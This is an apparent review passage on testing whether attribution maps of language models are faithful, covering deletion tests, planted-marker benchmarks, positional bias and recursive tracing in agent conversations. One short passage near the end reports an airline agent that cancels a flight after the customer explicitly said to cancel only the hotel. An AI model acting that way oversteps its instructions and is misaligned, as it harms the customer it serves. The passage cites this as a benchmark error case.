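Soft deletion has a bias of its own, which Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, identified and corrected. They start from a version for text-generating models, in which each word survives whole with a probability equal to its score. Let D be the distance between the model's predictions for the next word before and after the change (the Hellinger distance, from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for no overlap), and let D₀ be the distance when the whole input is blank. Then:

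soft sufficiency = max(0, D₀ − D(keep by score)) / D₀

soft comprehensiveness = D(remove by score) / D₀

Higher is better for both. The trouble is that the expected proportion of surviving words equals the average score. A method that hands out generous scores keeps more of the text, so the model's predictions change less and the method looks more faithful. The effect was large when Llama 3.1 8B classified film reviews:

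| Source of scores | Words kept on average | Soft sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random numbers | 80 | 0.132 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

Random numbers came second. Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, combines gradients with attention. Value Zeroing blanks out one word's representation at a time.

Their correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a target π. For example, four turns with scores of 0.81, 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01 have an average of 0.29. With α = ½, the scores become 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, with an average of 0.45. The order is the same, but the test keeps 45% of the turns on average instead of 29%. A second map that gave these higher scores without correction would have done better than the first on raw soft sufficiency. Correcting both maps to π =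 0.45 makes them identical, so they tie.

Huang and Chan repeat the test for 19 values of π, from 0.05 to 0.95, average 15 random deletions at each, and summarise each curve by the area under it. The shape of the curves is more informative than the area. If sufficiency is already high at a small π, a few words are enough to reproduce the output, so the evidence is compact. If comprehensiveness is high across the range, the scores cover broad evidence whose removal changes the output. Scores that spread credit over everything produce curves close to those of random numbers. Random numbers produced the most even scores of all and still did poorly on the corrected tests, so spreading scores evenly is not enough for a map to do well.

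Deleting the highlighted words is a much better way to tell a diffuse map from a noisy one than looking at it. The test should show compact evidence when a map correctly highlights a narrow band, and broad evidence when it highlights genuine signs throughout an interview. If the evidence is repeated, sufficiency should be high at a small π, but comprehensiveness should stay low until π is large enough to remove every copy.

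The results are less encouraging for the explanation methods. Huang and Chan compared nine sources of scores, including random numbers, on five datasets with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. No method dominated on sufficiency. Grad-ELLM had the highest average comprehensiveness on both models, but on one of them it led only because it scored 2.40 on a single dataset of yes-or-no questions. Three methods had higher averages across the other four datasets. On the other model, Grad-ELLM averaged 0.520 and random numbers averaged 0.499. Huang and Chan also used Grad-ELLM's scores on these same tests to choose how many of the model's layers it uses, which gives it an advantage. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama, Grad-ELLM again led on comprehensiveness (0.420, against 0.416 for attention and 0.377 for random numbers), while attention led on sufficiency.

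Most methods beat random numbers only when π, the share of words kept, was above about 0.5. Huang and Chan don't know whether this is because the models need a lot of context to do the task or because the methods put the top words in the wrong order. Either explanation is a problem for anyone who wants to point to a handful of turns, since a handful of turns corresponds to a π of 0.1 or less. However, the example curves come from single sentences averaging about 18 words, and keeping 10% of those leaves two words. Keeping 10% of an interview leaves around 200 tokens, so the curves for interviews could look quite different.

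The correction doesn't work on the published depression maps because their equal marks are equivalent to scores of 1 and 0, which don't change when raised to a positive power. To use the correction, a researcher would first have to replace the marks with weighted scores.

Huang and Chan also ran the tests with the model's attention frozen at its original values. Normally, if a test deletes one mention of a diagnosis, the model can attend more to the other. Freezing attention prevents this, so deleting the first mention should have a clear effect even when a restatement exists. The frozen test measures how much a turn contributed on the original run, while the normal test measures whether the model could have reached the same output without it.

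### Why the criteria disagree

Sarpong and Commey cite earlier evidence that faithfulness measures correlate weakly with each other, and that the method that scores highest on one measure often scores lowest on another. They advise using several measures and reporting where they disagree. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, explain why the disagreements arise. They call two criteria rank-non-equivalent if, for some model and input, the criteria rank two explanations in opposite orders.

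They prove this for comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity. Infidelity is the average squared error when the scores are used to predict how the output changes. Their example has four inputs, which could be four turns A, B, C and D. The model outputs 20 when all four are present. Removing only A lowers the output by 12, only B by 3, only C by 2 and only D by 1.

| Scores for A, B, C, D | Top two turns | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
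|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | A, B | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | B, C | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | C, D | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation does better on one criterion. The first perfectly predicts the effect of each deletion made on its own, yet its top two turns alone give an output of only 1, because A matters mainly in combination with C and D. The example has no measurement error, so a larger sample or a more careful experiment would not settle which explanation is better.

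Shanklin and colleagues describe a criterion for judging explanations by three choices: the set of altered inputs (the comparison), the kind of change that counts in the explanation's favour (the assessment), and how the results are combined (the aggregation). They rewrite eight published criteria in these terms and sort them into three groups. Correspondence criteria, such as infidelity, check whether the scores predict changes in the output. Dependence criteria, such as comprehensiveness, check whether disturbing the highlighted parts changes the output. A third group, which includes sufficiency, checks whether the highlighted parts can support the output or whether the rest can change without affecting it. The scheme does not cover retraining tests because they replace the model.

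Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement. An explanation can be accurate only about a definite claim, and highlighting a turn doesn't specify whether the model needs that turn or whether the turn is sufficient. This argument is convincing for the three criteria in the example, but it explains less about the gap between hard and soft deletion, which are both meant to test dependence. DeepLIFT, a relative of integrated gradients, ranked first of five methods on Zhao and Aletras's soft comprehensiveness and second worst on the ordinary version. The method of removal may be at fault here, and Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that such choices can be a matter of either definition or measurement.

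They advise stating all three choices and justifying them by the form of the explanation, the rules that apply to it and its purpose. They apply this to the notices that US lenders must send to people refused credit. In one example, a short credit history and high use of existing credit add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together, while missed payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. A Shapley method splits the 4 into 2 and 2, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and enquiries. But correcting either of the interacting factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the factors listed. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the notice would not help the applicant discover the error. Testing one change at a time can also miss factors, as with the repeated diagnosis, because a penalty that applies when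 either of two factors is bad remains after only one is corrected.

### Matching the test to the use

The same reasoning applies to a conversation map. The right test depends on what someone intends to do with it.

| Use of the map | Test | Result in the map's favour |
|---|---|---|
| Check whether a model relies on the interviewer's follow-ups | Delete all the follow-ups on one subject | A larger fall than for random interviewer turns of equal length |
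| Give a clinician a few turns to read | Keep only those turns | Almost the same confidence |
| Claim that evidence runs through the whole conversation | Soft tests over many values of π | Comprehensiveness above random across the range |
| Compare how much different turns contributed | Infidelity, with deletions of one or several turns | Scores that predict the falls |
| Show a participant which recorded statement to check | Correct that statement and every repeat of it | A clear change in the output |
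| Find out whether the other turns hold the same information | Remove the turns and retrain | A larger loss of accuracy than after random removal |

The most useful test for the dispute over interviewer prompts is the one in the first row, applied to a model that receives both speakers' words. The researcher should also delete the participant's statements of the same facts, first alone and then together with the interviewer's follow-ups. If the model's confidence falls only when both are deleted, it can reach the diagnosis from either one, and a map that marks only one will mislead anyone who tries to remove the shortcut.

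## Tests with planted evidence

Researchers can plant evidence by inserting text that determines the model's output, then check whether an explanation method finds it. Because they know which words the model relied on, they can judge how close a map comes to the correct one. A deletion test can only show that one map does better than another, or better than random words.

### Marker words that fix the label

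Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, turned this idea into a protocol for text classifiers. It has six steps:

1. Choose a kind of shortcut that the explanation should reveal, such as a single word that fixes the label.
2. Copy some texts from a real dataset, insert marker words, and label each copy according to the markers. Build a separate test set in which every text contains markers.
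3. Train one model on the original data plus the planted copies, and a control model of the same design on the original data alone.
4. Confirm that the first model labels nearly all the planted test texts correctly and that the control does no better than chance.
5. Rank the words of each planted test text by their attribution scores.
6. Measure how close to the top of the ranking the markers come.

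The accuracy check in step 4 justifies treating the markers as the correct answer. If the control is right only half the time, the rest of the text doesn't predict the planted label, so a model that is nearly always right must depend on the markers. In the study, planted models were at least 99.7% accurate on every planted test set, while the controls were 50% accurate. The planted copies made each dataset 20% larger and lowered average accuracy on ordinary texts by no more than 0.6 points. A film review's own tone might still agree with the planted label and help the model predict it, so Bastings and colleagues also tried planted labels that contradicted the original ones. The results were very similar.

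The researchers planted three kinds of shortcut. Suppose the markers are the invented words "zib" for negative and "dax" for positive. In the single-word shortcut, either marker determines the label by itself. In the context shortcut, a marker counts only if a third invented word is also present. In the ordered-pair shortcut, both markers are present and the first determines the label. For the two-word shortcuts, the researchers also added lone markers to ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that a marker alone would not identify a planted text.

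The protocol has two measures. Precision at k is the share of the k highest-ranked words that are markers, where k is the number of markers that matter. Mean rank is how far down the ranking a reader has to go, on average, to find all the markers that matter. If there are two such markers and they rank 1st and 150th, precision at 2 is 0.5 and the rank is 150.

The table shows precision on film reviews, the longest texts in the study at about 200 words. BERT is a transformer, and the LSTM is an older network that reads a text one word at a time. Random scores had a precision of 0.01 or less for the LSTM.

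| Method | BERT: single word | BERT: context | BERT: ordered pair | LSTM: single word | LSTM: context | LSTM: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, overall size | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Gradient, average value | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Gradient times input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients, masked or unknown-word baseline | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
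| LIME, 3,000 samples | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

No method does best in every test. The size of the gradient works best for BERT but poorly for two-word shortcuts in the LSTM. Other researchers had dismissed it because it can't separate evidence for a label from evidence against it. Small details of a method matter as much as the choice of method. The first two rows start from the same gradient, a list of several hundred numbers for each word. Averaging those numbers lets positive and negative values cancel, which lowers precision on BERT from 0.99 to 0.41. With integrated gradients, replacing the masked baseline with padding symbols lowers it from 0.99 to 0.28. Bastings and colleagues suggest that a poor configuration explains why an earlier study found planted words only 12–13% of the time.

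The results for LIME on BERT show why precision alone isn't enough. For the context shortcut, precision is 0.77 but the mean rank is 97. If at least one marker was always in the top two, both were there in 54% of reviews, and the second marker ranked around 200th on average in the other 46%. In those reviews, a map of the top few words would show only half of the shortcut. Precision can also be low when the ranking is good. On a dataset of toxic comments, gradient size had a precision of only 0.37 for single words in the LSTM, but a mean rank of 2, so the marker was usually at or near the top.

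All these figures come from one training run per model, so small differences between methods mean little. The large differences are a good reason to run the test on the kind of model whose map is in question. The accuracy check matters here too, because the depression graph network ignores word order. It could not learn the ordered-pair shortcut and would stay at chance, so a map that missed the markers would not show a fault in the keyword rule.

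Planted cues can also show what happens when the evidence is redundant. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) tests models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers without writing any text. The tests include 86 cases with planted rules, some of which apply if either of two triggers is present. Leave-one-out fails on those rules, as it does with the repeated diagnosis. Shapley methods calculated on probabilities, which level off near 1, recovered the relation between the triggers in 57–82% of cases, depending on the model. Calculated on log-odds, they recovered it in 89–100%. The calculation needs 512 altered versions of each text, which these models can process in one to three seconds.

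### A secret message in irrelevant text

Language models that answer questions need no retraining for a planted test. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues hid a short message in a long passage about something else. One message reads "The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is 'Yin'", and the surrounding text is about a weekend on an island off the coast of Maine. The prompt starts with an instruction to keep answers short and ends with a question asking for the password. The place and the password are invented, so the model can't have known the answer already. The researchers first checked that the model answered correctly, then used each explanation method to find what the word "Yin" in the answer depended on.

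Their measure is the hit ratio:

hit ratio = (scores of the instruction, the message and the question) / (scores of all the text)

The numerator of the hit ratio counts credit given to the instruction and the question as well as to the planted message, so a method that gave the message no credit could still score 100%. The instruction always comes first and the question last, so a method biased toward the start or end of a text also has an advantage.

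Zhang and colleagues ran most of their tests on Llama 2 7B, with texts of up to 4,000 tokens, and used two other models for texts of up to 10,000 tokens. The table gives some of the results for Mistral 7B, one of those two models. TokenSHAP estimates Shapley values from a sample of word combinations. AtMan suppresses the model's attention to one word at a time and measures the effect. AT2 learns from deletion experiments how much weight to give each attention head. The last two columns, calculated from the published ratios, compare the average score of a relevant token (instruction, message or question) with that of an irrelevant one.

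| Method | Hit ratio, 1,000 tokens | Hit ratio, 10,000 tokens | Relevant ÷ irrelevant, 1,000 | Relevant ÷ irrelevant, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores for all tokens | 7.2% | 0.7% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gradient size | 10.2% | 1.2% | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| TokenSHAP | 15.5% | 3.7% | 2.4 | 5.3 |
| AtMan | 20.2% | 3.1% | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| AT2 | 20.4% | 5.6% | 3.3 | 8.2 |
| Attention bias optimisation | 45.3% | 15.4% | 10.7 | 25.2 |

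In texts of 10,000 tokens, every existing method put more than 90% of its score on irrelevant text. Much of this went to common words such as "the" and "of", and to punctuation and paragraph breaks. Zhang and colleagues conclude that existing methods fail on long texts.

The last two columns suggest that AT2's hit ratio fell only because the longer text contained so much more irrelevant text. A relevant token scored about three times as much as an irrelevant one at 1,000 tokens and eight times as much at 10,000, so the method separated the two better in the longer text. The same is true of all six existing methods on both models that read 10,000 tokens. On Llama 2, however, four of the six methods became worse at separating relevant from irrelevant tokens between 1,000 and 4,000 tokens, and gradient times input ended up below the equal-scores baseline (1.7% against 1.9%).

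The study also goes too far in saying that the irrelevant text has no influence on the answer. The model can't get the password from it, but thousands of extra words may make the model slightly less certain. A perfectly faithful method might therefore give those words small scores that add up across the text.

### Poor ranking and spilled totals

The hit ratio, which is the message's share of the total attribution, can mislead. Suppose a message has 20 words that score 1.0 each, and 10,000 other words score 0.02 each. The hit ratio is only 20/(20 + 200), or 9%, even though the message's words rank highest and precision at 20 is 1.0. Now suppose the message's words score 0.5 each, another 20 words score 1.0 each, and the rest score 0. The hit ratio rises to 33%, but none of the 20 highest-ranked words is in the message, so precision at 20 falls to 0.

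The first map gives much of its total score to irrelevant words, while the second fails to rank the relevant words at the top. Which problem is worse depends on how the scores are used. The first doesn't affect someone who reads only the top-ranked words. On a timeline of 100 steps, the first map would give each step a background score of about 2, while the step containing the message would score nearly 22. But adding up the scores by turn would give a rambling answer of 1,000 irrelevant words a total of 20, the same as the message. Marking every word with a score above zero would mark the whole conversation.

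The existing methods rank words much better than you would expect from their hit ratios. Zhang and colleagues also removed the lowest-scoring words from long passages and asked a newer model, Qwen3 14B, questions about what was left. With half the words removed using AT2's ranking, accuracy was 81%, almost the same as with only a tenth removed. With 90% removed, it was 56%, against 4% for the equal-scores baseline. Results were poor only when very little text remained. With just the top 3% of words, accuracy was below 10%, though text that sparse may be hard to use even if the right words survive. This top 3% matters most for a map that marks only a few words in an interview.

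Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measure ranking directly in *DeltaTrace* by checking how much of the planted text appears in the top 10% of tokens. Their tests hide several sentences, and the model has to find two, four or eight pieces of information. Their method compares the original text with a version with the context masked, and divides the difference in the model's output among the masked words. It found 6 to 24 percentage points more of the planted text than FlashTrace, another recent method. But on the three tasks that asked about several different items, FlashTrace did better on a deletion test of the same model. A method that finds more of the planted sentences can therefore still be worse at predicting what happens when someone removes them.

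### Attention bias optimisation

Zhang and colleagues also propose a new method, based on an experiment with three contradictory passwords. The model usually answered with the first one. When they increased the model's attention to the second message, the probability of the second password rose from about 14% to 40%, and the answer changed.

Attention bias optimisation works backwards from this. It gives each input word i an adjustable number αᵢ, which is added to the model's attention to that word in every layer, and looks for the values that minimise

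−log p(answer) + λ Σ σ(αᵢ)

The first term rewards settings that make the answer more likely. The second penalizes boosting too many words, where σ maps each αᵢ to a value between 0 and 1 and λ sets the penalty's strength. After 50 to 200 rounds of adjustment, the αᵢ serve as the attribution scores.

The method roughly doubled or tripled the best earlier hit ratios on Mistral, but it still put about 85% of its total score on irrelevant text at 10,000 tokens. Part of the gain probably comes from how the hit ratio is calculated, because the penalty lowers the scores of unneeded words and this raises the ratio. The test that removes low-scoring words gives better evidence because it depends only on how the words rank. With 95% of the words removed, Qwen3 14B answered 51% of questions correctly with this method's ranking and 36% with AT2's.

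The scores also differ slightly from what a keyword map is meant to show. They identify words that would make the answer more likely if the model attended to them more, which need not be the words it relied on. The method has to solve a new optimisation problem for each output, which makes it slow and causes some variation between runs. The researchers have not yet tried it on dialogue.

### Preferences for certain words and positions

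A method may mark the right place for the wrong reason. In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) built 2,000 passages by joining an extract from a story to a science text that contains the answer to a question. Their score subtracts the story's share of the attribution from the science text's share. HETA scored highest on all four models, while attention rollout and integrated gradients had negative scores. But the science text always comes second, so a method that gives more weight to later words would do well and one that gives more weight to earlier words would do badly. Swapping the two texts in half the passages would fix this. The size of the reported gap is also hard to interpret, because a difference between two shares of the same total can't exceed 1, yet the best score is 5.1.

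Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, measured such preferences by labelling 20-token sequences at random, so that the model had no evidence to find. One dataset mixed the words "table" and "the" with full stops, another contained only full stops and commas, and each sequence in the third was a set of different punctuation marks in random order. They trained BERT and a newer version, ModernBERT, ten times on each dataset. As expected, the models did no better than guessing. They then applied six attribution methods to 1,000 test sequences and recorded the position of the highest-scoring token in each. If a method had no preference, each of the 20 positions should have had the highest score about 5% of the time.

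They used the Jensen–Shannon distance to measure how far the results departed from an even spread across the 20 positions, with 0 meaning no preference and 1 the greatest possible difference. If a method favoured one position and treated the other 19 alike, a distance of 0.07 would mean that the favoured position came top about 10% of the time, 0.45 would mean half the time, and 0.66 about three-quarters.

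| Position preference | Words and full stops | Full stops and commas | Mixed punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, average of six methods | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| BERT, plain gradient | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| ModernBERT, average of six methods | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| ModernBERT, plain gradient | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| ModernBERT, LIME | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

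The plain gradient usually had the strongest position bias, in one case mostly toward the first token. ModernBERT tended to have weaker position bias than BERT but stronger bias toward particular words or symbols (lexical bias). Its average lexical distances were 0.15, 0.06 and 0.29, compared with 0.05, 0.04 and 0.19 for BERT.

The same trained models produced distances of 0.66 with one method and 0.07 with another, so much of the positional bias must come from the method. But some of it may come from the model. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) measured how much importance four language models gave to each position. The pattern hardly changed when the words were scrambled (a correlation above 0.99), which suggests that the models themselves are biased towards certain positions. A faithful map should show that bias. However, the study also used a gradient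 method, so its results don't fully separate the model's bias from the method's.

Kamp and colleagues found smaller preferences in real text. They joined three sentences that each described a cause and its effect, or three that didn't, in all six possible orders. Both models could tell the two kinds of text apart almost perfectly. Since each sentence appeared equally often in each place, the top-scoring word would have been in the last sentence a third of the time if position had no effect. For BERT it was there somewhat more often, particularly in texts without any causal sentences. A position preference therefore seems to matter most when there is little evidence to mark. This is a concern for control interviews in depression research, where the model may have nothing specific to find.

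Deletion tests detected none of this. In the random-label experiment, comprehensiveness and sufficiency were close to zero for every method, because deleting words makes little difference to a model that relies on none of them. The plain gradient therefore looked no worse than LIME. Kamp and colleagues found that the method that differed most from the others also had the strongest position preference in all six combinations of model and dataset. Disagreement with other methods could therefore be a useful warning sign, although some of this overlap is to be expected. If most methods have little position preference, the one that differs most from the group will usually have the strongest preference.

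On a timeline map, a bias toward the first or last words would create a band across the top or bottom, even if the interviews differed in length. A reader could easily conclude that the model classifies people by their opening words, although the band would appear for both depressed and control participants.

A method's preference for certain words would be harder to spot than a preference for certain positions. If a method favoured question words, the interviewer's scripted "how" and "why" would form narrow bands, while the participants' use of those words would be scattered, much like the published contrast between the two speakers' maps. The graph network behind those maps ignores word order, so a position preference can't explain them, but a word preference could. Position preferences are a greater risk for maps of transformers such as Longformer.

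### A proposed test for interviews

The following test is a proposal, since neither Burdisso and colleagues nor Watawana and colleagues planted evidence in their interviews. It would check whether a map can recover who supplied the evidence and how widely it was spread, both of which the researcher already knows.

The researcher would take real transcripts, assign new labels at random and insert invented marker words that determine those labels. Making ten copies of each DAIC-WOZ training interview, each with the markers planted differently, would give 1,070 transcripts. All copies of an interview would have to stay in the same split, or the model could be tested on transcripts it had nearly memorised.

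| Markers in | Number of turns | Correct map |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewer's words | 1 | One interviewer turn |
| Interviewer's words | 20 | Twenty interviewer turns |
| Participant's words | 1 | One participant turn |
| Participant's words | 20 | Twenty participant turns |

In the twenty-turn versions, if "dax" appeared in every turn and any one occurrence settled the label, the model might use only the first, and a map with a single mark would be correct. A better rule would put either "zib" or "dax" in each turn and let the majority decide the label. With 13 of one and 7 of the other, no single turn is enough to determine the label. The researcher could confirm that the model counts the markers by replacing one word with the other, one turn at a time, and checking that the output changes when the majority does.

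In the single-turn versions, the marker should appear at different points, such as 10%, 50% and 90% of the way through. If the band on the map moves with the marker, the map reflects where the evidence is. If the band doesn't move, the likely cause is a position preference or the way the map is built.

Planting a single marker in the participant's words would give the most useful result. If the map still looked diffuse, the published participant maps could also look diffuse even if those networks relied on very few words. The graph network's keyword rule gives some reason to expect this, because words unrelated to the label could fall on either side of the one-half threshold. In a vocabulary of 250 words, more than 100 might count as keywords alongside the one that mattered. If twenty markers spread through the interviewer's turns produced a narrow band, the published interviewer bands would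 be weaker evidence that the network relied on a few questions. If the map were right in all four cases, the contrast between the speakers would be much harder to dismiss as an artefact.

Another version could test Watawana and colleagues' claim that interviewer-only models exploit the position of questions as well as their wording. The same marker would appear in every interview, early in interviews with one label and late in those with the other. The graph network should remain at chance, but Longformer might learn the rule. A map could then only mark the same word in every interview, and a reader would have to notice that its position differed between the groups.

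### How planted cues differ from real signs

An invented word that always determines the label is about the easiest evidence for a method to find. Real signs of depression take many forms and are less reliable. A person may describe exhaustion without using the word "tired", and people who aren't depressed get tired too.

Methods have more trouble when planted cues are even slightly more realistic. In the film reviews, most methods found a single marker nearly every time but did much worse with two. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) planted shortcuts in restaurant and business reviews and measured the average Shapley score of the planted words. For BERT, a single word that reliably indicated the top rating scored 1.58. Weakening the link between the word and the rating from full strength to 0.8 lowered the score to 0.53. When any of several synonyms could serve as the cue, the score was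 0.33 at full strength and 0.08 at 0.8. These lower scores may well reflect the model accurately, since it has less reason to rely on a weaker cue, but a word that scores 0.08 is much harder to spot among thousands of others than one that scores 1.58.

Failing a planted test is more informative than passing one. If a method can't find an invented word that decides the label, it is unlikely to find subtler evidence in the same kind of model. But even a method that passes may miss signs that are weak, varied or spread across several turns. The test also uses a different model from the one that produced the original map. The test model has learned an unusually strong cue, and the same method may work less well on a model that relies on hundreds of weak ones.

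## Tests on conversations where later turns restate earlier ones

In a planted test, the researcher inserts each marker directly, so no turn gets its evidence from another. In real conversations, later turns often repeat, summarise or act on earlier ones. Flat attribution, which scores all the earlier turns in one pass, may then trace the evidence only as far back as the latest restatement. Tang and colleagues built a method and a benchmark for this problem, using conversations between users, most of them simulated, and AI agents (language models that can also call tools such as a booking database).

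### The airline refund

The main example is a customer-service conversation. In turn 28, the agent tells a customer that "your travel insurance will provide a full refund". That claim depends on turn 24, where the agent decided that the customer was eligible. The agent based that decision on a health reason the customer gave in turn 23 and an insurance entry in the booking record, which a tool returned in turn 9. The agent could find the record only because the customer had given a user ID in turn 3.

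Flat attribution misses turns 3 and 23 and gives its highest score to turn 27, which confirms the cancellation but contains nothing about insurance. Checking turn 27 would therefore neither support nor refute the claim.

Tang and colleagues call this failure provenance collapse. Once an assistant turn has restated a fact, the model can read it there and attend very little to the original source, which then gets a low score. That low score can be correct. If the model took the customer's eligibility from turn 24, an explanation of that single step should credit turn 24. The score misleads only a reader who wants to know where the information originally came from. Turn 27 is a poor answer in either case, because it doesn't contain the fact.

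### How Tokengeist works

Tang and colleagues' method, Tokengeist, repeats flat attribution from one turn to the next:

1. Take the words to be explained and score every earlier sentence with an existing attribution method.
2. Give each earlier turn the score of its highest-scoring sentence, and keep up to three turns.
3. If a kept turn comes from the user or contains system instructions, treat it as a source and stop there.
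4. If it is an assistant turn, make that whole turn the new text to explain and return to step 1, using only the turns before it.
5. Go back at most eight links, then remove any link that scores below 85% of the strongest link from the same turn.

Tool results need a separate rule because a database produced the text, not the language model, so there is no attention to read. Tokengeist links the result to the assistant turn that called the tool and continues the trace from there. In the airline example, the trace goes from the booking record to the lookup, and then towards the user ID.

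The result is a graph in which each turn points to the earlier turns it depends on. One weakness is that step 4 explains the whole assistant turn. If turn 24 had also mentioned a seat change, the trace could also have followed that change back to its source, even though it was unrelated to the refund.

### The benchmark and its results

The benchmark, MTCABench, has 3,970 passages to explain, taken from 685 conversations. ConFETTI, a set of dialogues about tasks such as travel, banking and medical appointments, supplies 109 of the conversations. The other 576 come from TauBench, which covers airline and retail customer service. Conversations average 17 turns in ConFETTI and 27 in TauBench. The longest path from a passage back to a source averages 3.6 links in ConFETTI and 6.9 in TauBench, with a maximum of 17.

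Each passage has a reference graph, and four measures compare a method's graph with it. Node F1 measures whether the method found the right turns, and edge F1 measures whether it drew the right links between them. Source recall is the share of original sources the method found. Span F1 measures how well the highlighted words within those turns match the reference words.

The table averages the results for four open models. The attribution method is attention, averaged over all layers and heads.

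| Measure | ConFETTI: flat | ConFETTI: recursive | TauBench: flat | TauBench: recursive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node F1 | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.69 |
| Edge F1 | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.52 |
| Source recall | 34% | 92% | 15% | 87% |
| Span F1 | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.36 |

For individual models, source recall rose from 11–38% to 82–94%. Recursion also improved every other attribution method that Tang and colleagues tried.

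Some of the gain in edge F1 comes from how the measure works. Flat attribution draws links only from the final passage, so it can get at most one link right in a chain of seven. Even with no wrong links, its recall would be 1/7 and its F1 0.25. Source recall is a fairer comparison, because a flat method could in principle give the original source a high score. But recall doesn't penalise extra turns, and the traces on TauBench reach about 18 turns on average in conversations of 27, although Tokengeist removes weak links before scoring. Node F1 does penalise extra turns, and it also rises steeply, so the gain doesn't come only from selecting more of the conversation. A flat method that could select as many turns as the recursive one would make a better comparison.

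Span F1 is the most important of the four measures for a keyword map, and it is the lowest. The method usually finds the right turn but is much less reliable at identifying which words in it matter, partly because the method scores whole sentences, while the reference may contain only a date or an ID.

### Recursion, tools and distance

Tokengeist adds both recursion and the tool rule to flat attribution, so Tang and colleagues also tested the tool rule without recursion. The rule alone raised edge F1 on ConFETTI from 0.38 to 0.57, more than half of the total gain, and accounted for about a third of the gain on TauBench. But it did little to help find sources in long chains, raising source recall on TauBench only from 15% to 16%, compared with 87% for full recursion.

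They also replaced attention with two different scorers. One of them, ContextCite, works like LIME, hiding random combinations of sentences. Adding recursion raised its edge F1 from 0.38 to 0.66 on ConFETTI and from 0.17 to 0.49 on TauBench, so the benefit isn't specific to attention. But ContextCite took 70 seconds per passage on TauBench, compared with just over one second for attention.

The other scorer measures only how similar two pieces of text are in meaning, without using the model under study. With recursion, it found 81% of the sources on ConFETTI and 77% on TauBench, although its edge F1 was only 0.37 and 0.15. Tang and colleagues take this as evidence that recursion is mainly responsible for finding sources. It also means that high source recall is weak evidence about what a model used, since a text search can find most of the sources without using the model.

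The evidence that restatement matters more than distance is less convincing. Sources that are many links away also tend to be many turns away, and models may make poor use of distant text even when nobody has restated it. Tang and colleagues compared sources at similar distances. Among ConFETTI sources within four turns of the passage, flat attention found 65% of those one link away and 30% of those two or three links away. They emphasise the drop to 0% at four or more links, but call that group of 15 cases too small to interpret. Among sources one link away, recovery fell by about the same amount, from 65% within four turns to 32% at ten or more turns. The TauBench pattern is similar. Both restatement and distance seem to matter, and recursion helps with both because it replaces one long search with several short ones.

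### What the reference graphs can establish

GPT-5.4 chose the passages, and four models from the same family independently drew the reference graphs. Tang and colleagues took a majority vote among the graphs, and one of the researchers judged 52 difficult passages without knowing which model had drawn which graph. The three newest of these models agreed closely, with node F1 between 0.91 and 0.93. But models from one family may share mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent people.

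Human checking was more limited. Three of the researchers reviewed 100 of GPT-5.4's early graphs and judged that 95% were correct or had only minor problems. All three had given the same rating in 64 cases before discussing them. An automatic check found formal defects, such as a quotation that wasn't in the cited turn, in 19% of the early graphs and none of the final set.

Even a perfect reference graph would only show how the facts in the transcript are related, and a model may not use those relations to produce its answer. It might guess a likely value, or take a fact from a restatement that the annotators ignored. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they measure agreement with an annotation standard, not with the model's internal causes.

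Another limitation of the TauBench results is that GPT-4.1 wrote the agent's turns, while the attention came from smaller models reading the finished transcript. To address this, Tang and colleagues had two of those models regenerate the assistant turns, and kept only the passages for which the model had written every assistant turn on the reference path. Recursion still helped. For example, it raised Llama 3.1 8B's edge F1 on ConFETTI from 0.53 to 0.83, although the passages they kept tended to have shorter chains.

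In this experiment, when Llama processed its own transcript with exactly the same context as before, its attention matched the attention from the original generation almost perfectly in all 36 turns checked. Without the original system instructions, the three highest-ranked source turns stayed the same in only one of the 36. A map of a language model's output may therefore be wrong if the researcher reconstructs the conversation without its system instructions.

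The benchmark includes passages in which the agent made a mistake. In one, a customer asks to cancel a flight and a hotel, then immediately says to cancel only the hotel. The agent cancels the flight anyway. The reference trace for its report of the cancellation leads to the first request, because the agent followed that instruction. A map that marked the correction would look more sensible, since the agent should have used it, but would be less faithful. On passages with such errors, recursion raised the F1 for finding the source of the mistake from 0.16 to 0.66.

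### Models that write out their reasoning

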